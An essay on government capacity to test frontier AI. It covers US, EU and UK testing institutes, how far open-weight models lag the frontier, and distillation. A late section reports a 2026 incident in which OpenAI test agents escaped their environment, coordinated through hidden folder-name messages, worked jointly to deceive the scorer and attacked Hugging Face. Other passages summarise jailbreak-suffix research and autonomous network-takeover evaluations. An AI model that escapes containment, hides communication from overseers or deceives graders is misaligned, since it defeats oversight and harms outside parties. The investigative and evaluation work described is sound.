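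In 1995 the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice. Congress had created the office in 1972 to study new technologies, under a board with equal numbers of members from each party. By the end, the office had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million, and had produced some 750 reports. The Republicans who won both houses in 1994 had promised to cut the cost of government, starting with Congress itself. Critics said that the office took too long over its reports and duplicated the work of other agencies. Defenders answered that Congress now had to rely more heavily on lobbyists and on the executive branch it was supposed to oversee. Both complaints had some merit, because a two-year study is of little use to a committee that votes next month, and a company with a stake in the vote may give the committee biased advice.

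The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995 after Congress stopped funding it, although Congress never repealed the law that set it up. Its last budget would be worth roughly $45 million today, more than four times what the American testing institute receives. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, opened a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

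This closure explains only part of the gap. The office advised legislators and did not test products. It wrote its reports with help from outside panels and contractors, so had it survived, Congress would probably have had better general literacy in AI and clearer accounts of the policy choices, but few people able to probe a frontier system. Germany and Britain kept similar parliamentary offices, and their governments still had to look for AI expertise.

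More recent cuts have reached operational staff. Early in 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed large numbers of probationary federal employees, because they have little legal protection. In most fields these are junior staff, but in AI they included some of the specialists the government had hired only the year before. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, lost about 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, and Frazier and Rozenshtein report that it then planned to fill more than 300 critical posts. According to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*, many of CISA's long-standing partners no longer trust it to give guidance or help. New recruits will need time to regain that trust.

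### The American testing institute

All five causes have affected the US testing institute. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, an order of September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After that order, the institute became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name.

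The US centre's funding has hardly changed since it was renamed. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If every employee earned the maximum General Schedule salary and benefits added a third, $10 million would pay for about 38 people and no computing time. In practice many would earn less, but the centre also has to buy equipment and cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as well as AI.

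The centre nevertheless had some standing among developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden years. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions published assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but says the centre had disclosed little about its methods. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. The company probably preferred one civilian tester it already knew to several unfamiliar security agencies, but it also had direct experience of the centre's work.

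In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. He had the background the centre needed, and neither pay nor a slow hiring process had kept him out of government, but the White House removed him after four days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post account that officials acted after realising where he had worked. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the decision to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. A former lab employee may well have a conflict of interest when testing that lab's models, and the government could reasonably have kept Burns away from Anthropic's. But excluding everyone with such ties would rule out a large share of the people who have ever worked on a frontier system.

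His successor, Chris Fall, was a neuroscientist by training who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to a Politico report cited by Financial Express, he took part in the talks with Anthropic over restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, has been acting director since.

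In June Trump signed the executive order asking companies to show the government powerful models before release. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The White House also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and a national security memo from the same week left the centre out of its section on AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV notes that the centre was not named among the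 participants.

Security officials' argument for the halt was that a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws may help an attacker choose a tool. But other specialists cannot correct tests they never see, and researchers who plan to return to a university or company want work to show for their years in government. If the halt lasts, it could make recruitment harder even if salaries stay the same.

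In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

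According to the Associated Press, supporters of the arrangement argue that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument deserves some weight, since formal independence inside the Commerce Department had brought the centre only $10 million a year and little influence. Findings that reach the president within hours may affect a model's release when findings published online would not. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy, also heads the federal personnel office, so he is unusually well placed to get testers hired. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the force is considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims.

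Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* gives these critics some support. It reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

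Closeness also makes the centre depend on particular people, who come and go. Cairncross lost his job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report, quotes an unnamed person as saying that Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee. His replacement, Kirsten Davies, has run cybersecurity at large companies, so the change may bring more expertise to the White House, but the centre's staff now have to brief another new superior. The extra money has not yet appeared.

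### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers and relative stability that the American centre lacks. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier systems. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through a programming interface or its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

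In 2025, the European Commission put the staff of its AI Office at more than 125. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists, and the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in European industry, so the figure gives little indication of how many people could run a difficult evaluation. A smaller safety unit deals with the most capable models.

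The office has faced familiar obstacles in recruiting technical staff. It hires many of its technology specialists as contract agents, and basic pay in the highest contract category starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. EU staff must normally be citizens of a member state, which since Brexit has excluded most British researchers, including many in London, Europe's largest centre of frontier AI work. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and the news outlet Euractiv reported the following summer that it had still not filled the post.

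The Commission has tried to fill the gap with outside experts. The law provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can warn the office about dangerous models. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Using outside experts gets skilled people to work sooner than permanent recruitment does. But the office still needs staff who can judge contractors' work, and it has to be careful about firms that also work for the companies under examination.

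Europe's difficulties show that political instability is only part of the explanation. The AI Office has had trouble finding technical staff, even though its head was not dismissed after four days and it does not depend on a yearly argument over $10 million. Its powers reduce the effect of secrecy, since a company that refuses to answer its questions now risks a fine, but how much the office learns from the answers will depend on the expertise of the staff who read them.

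### Proposed remedies

The AI Talent Act deals mainly with slow and clumsy hiring. The bill would create specialist recruiting teams in US agencies and at the federal personnel office, have experts in the field assess candidates, and let agencies share lists of those who pass. An engineer whom one department could not hire for lack of a vacancy could then apply to another without starting again. These changes are sensible and inexpensive, but they would not close the pay gap or help researchers who are not citizens.

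In December 2025 the administration took a different approach with the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years each at salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000. Short terms suit a field where knowledge quickly goes out of date, and people may accept low pay for two years but not for a career. But testers might leave just as they become good at the job, and those who hope to join a private lab afterwards have a reason not to offend it.

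Obernolte's bill on the testing centre addresses funding and, to some degree, instability. It would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, an amount Obernolte called "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

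A statute gives limited protection. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withholding its money, even though the office had been established by statute. An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the $20 million each year. Authorising that money would not have kept Burns in his job. To protect the director, Congress would need to limit the president's freedom to dismiss him, which would raise constitutional objections. Alternatively, it could guarantee publication of the centre's findings, so that a change of director did less damage.

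Fist and colleagues make recommendations in seven areas, including state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand automated AI research and respond to it. They say the package as a whole should, among other things, cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arrive, and avoid building a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Hiring competent testers easily meets the first requirement, because a government that buys and regulates software would have work for them anyway. The second is harder to meet when the testers report to the White House, which has already barred one company from federal work and then restricted its models.

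Their transparency proposals aim to reduce secrecy. They want companies to voluntarily publish what they know about the general science of AI progress, with legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The department would then regularly receive technical documents about the world's most advanced AI systems, but its specialists in such matters work mostly at CAISSI, which has a budget of $10 million a year.

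## Whether the expertise exists only inside private labs

Calls for a public lab often rest on the claim that the people who understand frontier AI all work for a few companies. Schneier and Sanders (2023) wrote in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that technical expertise was becoming more open but remained heavily concentrated in a handful of firms. Sebastien Laye went further in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), tracing nearly all leading research teams back to Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

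People who say the expertise exists only inside private labs may mean that nobody outside the labs understands frontier systems, that only the labs' staff have trained systems of that size, or that only the labs know about systems they haven't released. If nobody outside understood frontier systems, a government would have to hire its testers from the labs or go without. If outsiders understood them but had never trained one, a government could test and regulate competently, but a new public lab would start without training experience. If outsiders lacked only knowledge of unreleased systems, a law granting access might be enough.

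### Where the researchers, models and chips are

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the move from universities to companies in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In the broader list of notable models in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, industry's share was nearly 90% in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

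Companies' share of AI computing power has also grown. It rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025 in the dataset of 500 AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and secretive owners are probably harder to count, so the true private share could well be higher.

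These figures are only indirect evidence of expertise, because they show where people work and who owns the computers. "Industry" includes banks, carmakers and small start-ups that have never trained a large model. The statistics also list a model under the company that trained it, even if some of the methods came from a university.

### What outsiders understand

Some of those methods came from universities. Stanford researchers published FlashAttention in 2022, a way of calculating attention that moves much less data in and out of a chip's memory, and developers throughout the industry adopted it. A year later another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate scoring model. Meta used it in training Llama 3. The researchers who improved these training methods presumably understood them.

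Outsiders have also found flaws that the developers had missed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the team had never seen. Outside researchers can therefore find some flaws in private models by studying open-weight ones.

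Some experts outside the labs used to work inside them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic before returning to the University of Toronto. Both worked on safety rather than on large training runs, so they are better evidence of testing skill outside the labs than of training skill. Anyone who leaves a lab also starts to fall behind, like Daniel in the earlier example.

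There are limits to what outsiders can study. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that open weights provide only the finished product, usually without the training data or the decisions behind it. The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended setup of at least 64 chips, more than many university groups have. Companies have also become less forthcoming. The average developer score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the questions also changed between the two editions.

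The claim that nobody outside the labs understands frontier systems is therefore false. Outsiders know the general methods well and can test a system competently if they have access to it, but they know much less about how any particular leading model was made.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most open-weight models come from companies other than the three leading American labs, so they offer a rough measure of how quickly know-how spreads. If only those three labs knew how to build frontier models, everyone else's models should be far behind and falling further back.

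Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its researchers used it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the world's leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the data. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

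The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was roughly twice as large on private tests as on public ones. CAISI (2026), as the American testing institute was then called, found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on the institute's own selection. The model scored 97% on one public set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% on an unpublished programming test, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

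Other comparisons cover particular skills or later models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports work by the UK's AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware summarises a study by Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
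|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks combined | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK institute, cyber tasks (The Decoder) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, length of task completed (Tom's Hardware) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
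| Raschka, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The sources disagree about the trend. The British institute found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The institute's ranges for 2025 and July 2026 both include that estimate, so it doesn't settle whether the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed.

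None of these comparisons can include models that developers keep to themselves, because outsiders can't test them. If the leaders' best internal systems are well ahead of their products, the true gap is larger than the comparisons show. On the other hand, private tests may slightly underrate open-weight models, because testers sometimes run them through hosting companies that set them up badly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the same coding work that has made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, which would be surprising if the models were good only at benchmarks.

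### How much the followers owe to copying

A short gap would be weak evidence of the followers' know-how if they had simply trained their models on the leaders' answers. Some do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by a member of the team behind the open model Olmo 3, concludes that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to make much difference. Moonshot and MiniMax together had over 16 million, which might come to 150–400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably, since a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion.

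But copying doesn't replace the later stages of training. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer needs the software, practice tasks and chips to generate them. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise describes copied outputs mostly as a way to start training, and attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning. Both writers have built models partly on other developers' outputs, so they know the technique first-hand but may also be inclined to play down how much it helps.

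Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a guess, based on patchy evidence, that copying a stronger model may reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of that evidence is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own, stronger R1. The smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34% on the science questions.

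A rough calculation converts such a saving into time. Suppose that copying lets a developer reach a given level with a third of the compute. Suppose too that the leaders' effective compute, meaning the size of their training runs multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows fifteenfold a year, a round figure in line with published estimates. Without copying, the developer would fall behind by a further

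12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 4.9 months

With a fivefold saving, the figure is about seven months. Without copying, a gap of four to ten months would become roughly nine to seventeen. So copying may explain a good part of why the followers are so close, but without it they would probably still be only around a year behind, and staying that close requires a great deal of skill of their own.

### Who has trained large models

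DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a newcomer catching up. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 describes the model's design and training. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that takes 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million GPU-hours, which implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip. That speed is plausible for the hardware, so outsiders can confirm that the company's widely doubted figures are at least consistent with each other. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only that run at an assumed rental price, and excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

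The company also published its method of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. DeepSeek's has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

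If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing the training. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley used similar training to teach a small model to check and correct its own work in a number game, and said the computing cost less than $30. The idea had spread from a secretive company to a university in under five months. The Berkeley group reproduced it only on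 a small scale, though, while DeepSeek, with thousands of chips, made it work in a large model.

DeepSeek's staff are also evidence against Laye's family tree. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), traced the careers of the researchers behind its main papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, in 2019, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model released the previous December.

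These developers are still private companies. The strongest evidence from outside industry is Olmo, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute publishes the weights, training data, code, logs and saved copies of the model from intermediate stages, so a newcomer can see what the team did and repeat parts of it. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's study came with a full account of the training data. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, released in November 2025, builds on DeepSeek's method. According to Epoch AI, the model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. The team still needed outside computing power to generate training data. Interconnects mentions millions of GPU-hours on the government's Frontier supercomputer and cloud credits through NAIRR.

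Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leaders' models by estimated training compute. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, but the Llama 3.1 figure is Meta's own and the Olmo 3 figure is calculated from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, non-profit | about 1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
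| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶, speculative |

The non-profit's largest run in the table used about a twentieth of the compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Public labs have trained large models too, but none at the frontier. The followers' runs have since grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The parameter count alone is not enough to work out the training compute, because models of this kind usually use only a small part of the network for each token.

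Experience with large-scale training matters because new problems appear at that scale. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. A team that has trained only on a few hundred chips will have seen few such failures.

Computing power without expertise doesn't guarantee good results either. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index, although Grok 4 came out only about six months earlier and may have used nearly ninety times the training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi benefited from newer methods, but even if the estimate is far too high, xAI got a poor result for the compute it used.

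Probably only private companies have trained systems at frontier scale. But several Chinese companies have come close with mostly home-grown teams, so a newcomer doesn't have to learn from the staff of the leading American labs. These companies had ample money and thousands of chips, and they ran many experiments of their own. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A public lab would also need to plan for experiments, because its staff would learn how to train such systems by running them.

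### Facts about unreleased systems

Knowledge of unreleased systems is much more concentrated inside the labs that build them. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and they never sell some models. According to Interconnects, frontier labs have internal-only models that generate training data for their products.

An internal model also caused the most serious known AI security incident of 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the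 road ahead* (2026). OpenAI learned what its agents had done only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). As in the Medicare case, the company had the records before anyone there understood them.

OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigate at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

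By mistake, the test had given some agents impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and began leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its "flags", the secret strings that prove a successful break-in, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. But they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it, so they started large joint projects to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and had little interest in stealing answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched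 on the check the agents were trying to evade.

Three people who did not work for a private frontier lab did most of this difficult analysis in weeks, which is good evidence that skilled outsiders can make sense of a frontier system's behaviour once they have the records. They also needed the company's help. They first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. There were too many transcripts for them to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free model credits from OpenAI to give much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

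OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the continuing compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that they worded some of the report to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A government inspector with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited.

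Few people outside the labs know the facts about their unreleased systems, because the companies control access. The companies could change that quickly, and in principle they could show a competent official everything METR's team needed.

### When AI writes the research code

Developers increasingly have AI agents write research code, which affects who can acquire the know-how. Tan and colleagues describe how agents help small open-source projects plan software, write it and reproduce the code behind published research. A university group that could not afford engineers to set up training on many chips can now get much of that work from an AI subscription. This makes it easier to catch up on methods that are already public.

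People can get a program to work without learning much from it, however. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not faster on average by a statistically significant margin, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment was small and did not involve training models, but a ministry that wants staff who can spot a failing training run should probably have them debug a few themselves.

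The best agents also belong to the companies that outsiders are trying to catch up with. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, which could create legal trouble for a public lab that relied on them. The companies can run more copies of their best models and use them before anyone else. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the resulting speed-up was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow over the next few years. If it does, the gap between the leaders and everyone else could widen even if both groups' stocks of chips grew at the same rate.

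Agents may also make less of this knowledge tacit, because they leave a transcript of every attempt, including the rejected ideas that human researchers often don't record. A newcomer could in principle learn from those transcripts, but the transcripts would be on the company's servers.

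## What government testing institutes can learn without building models

Britain has tested the leading companies' models since 2023 without training a frontier system of its own. The published results from its AI Security Institute (AISI) show a good deal about what models can do and how easily someone can bypass their safeguards, but much less about why a model acts as it does or what the next one will be like.

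### How Britain set up its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalled in a New York Times profile of the AI Security Institute (AISI), carried by The Indian Express, that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a directorate of the science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

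AISI hired quickly. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers and recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and three months later its technical team had more than 30 researchers. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, many of whom had worked for intelligence agencies, universities or technology companies.

Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. This is almost the same as the American federal ceiling of $197,200, so a pay cap alone can't explain why the British institute has grown while the American one has struggled. The same salary is more competitive in London, where technology companies generally pay less than in San Francisco. Even so, many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, according to the profile. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his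 early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion.

The larger difference is in budget. AISI has about £66 million a year, according to Mint, against $10 million for the American institute. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Most of the money is therefore available for computing time, contractors and research grants. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over four years, the £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by almost half.

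### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of AISI's main evaluations measures whether a model can take over a company's computer network without human help. In simpler cyber tests, the model solves one puzzle at a time by exploiting a weakness to find a hidden "flag". No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but kept from general release, succeeded 73% of the time. But a real intruder has to combine dozens of such steps across many machines.

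AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of that longer kind. The testers built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. They estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, then works alone until it finishes or uses up 100 million tokens. The testers count the steps it completes.

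In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish all 32. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Reported | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
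| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |

With only ten attempts each, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six with a rate from about 31% to 83% (95% intervals). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before, so this is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

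The test is easier than a real attack because no security staff are watching the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got in. The token limit, however, makes the test harder than a real attack. The model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, so an attacker willing to pay for more might do better.

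Sceptics reasonably warn against reading too much into such scores. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But AISI tests what a model can do for an attacker who has got past its safeguards, which most customers never do. A few months without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of what attackers will learn to do later. In October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Finding flaws is a different skill from taking over a network, but the two are useful together.

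Outside testers can also run the same tasks on several companies' models before release and keep doing so for years, while a company can compare its own unreleased model only with the products its rivals already sell. AISI found that the best models completed fewer than 5% of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by late 2025.

### How quickly a test becomes too easy

By December 2026, The Last Ones could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI had built harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major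 Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The two Astra models found routes the testers had not known about. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

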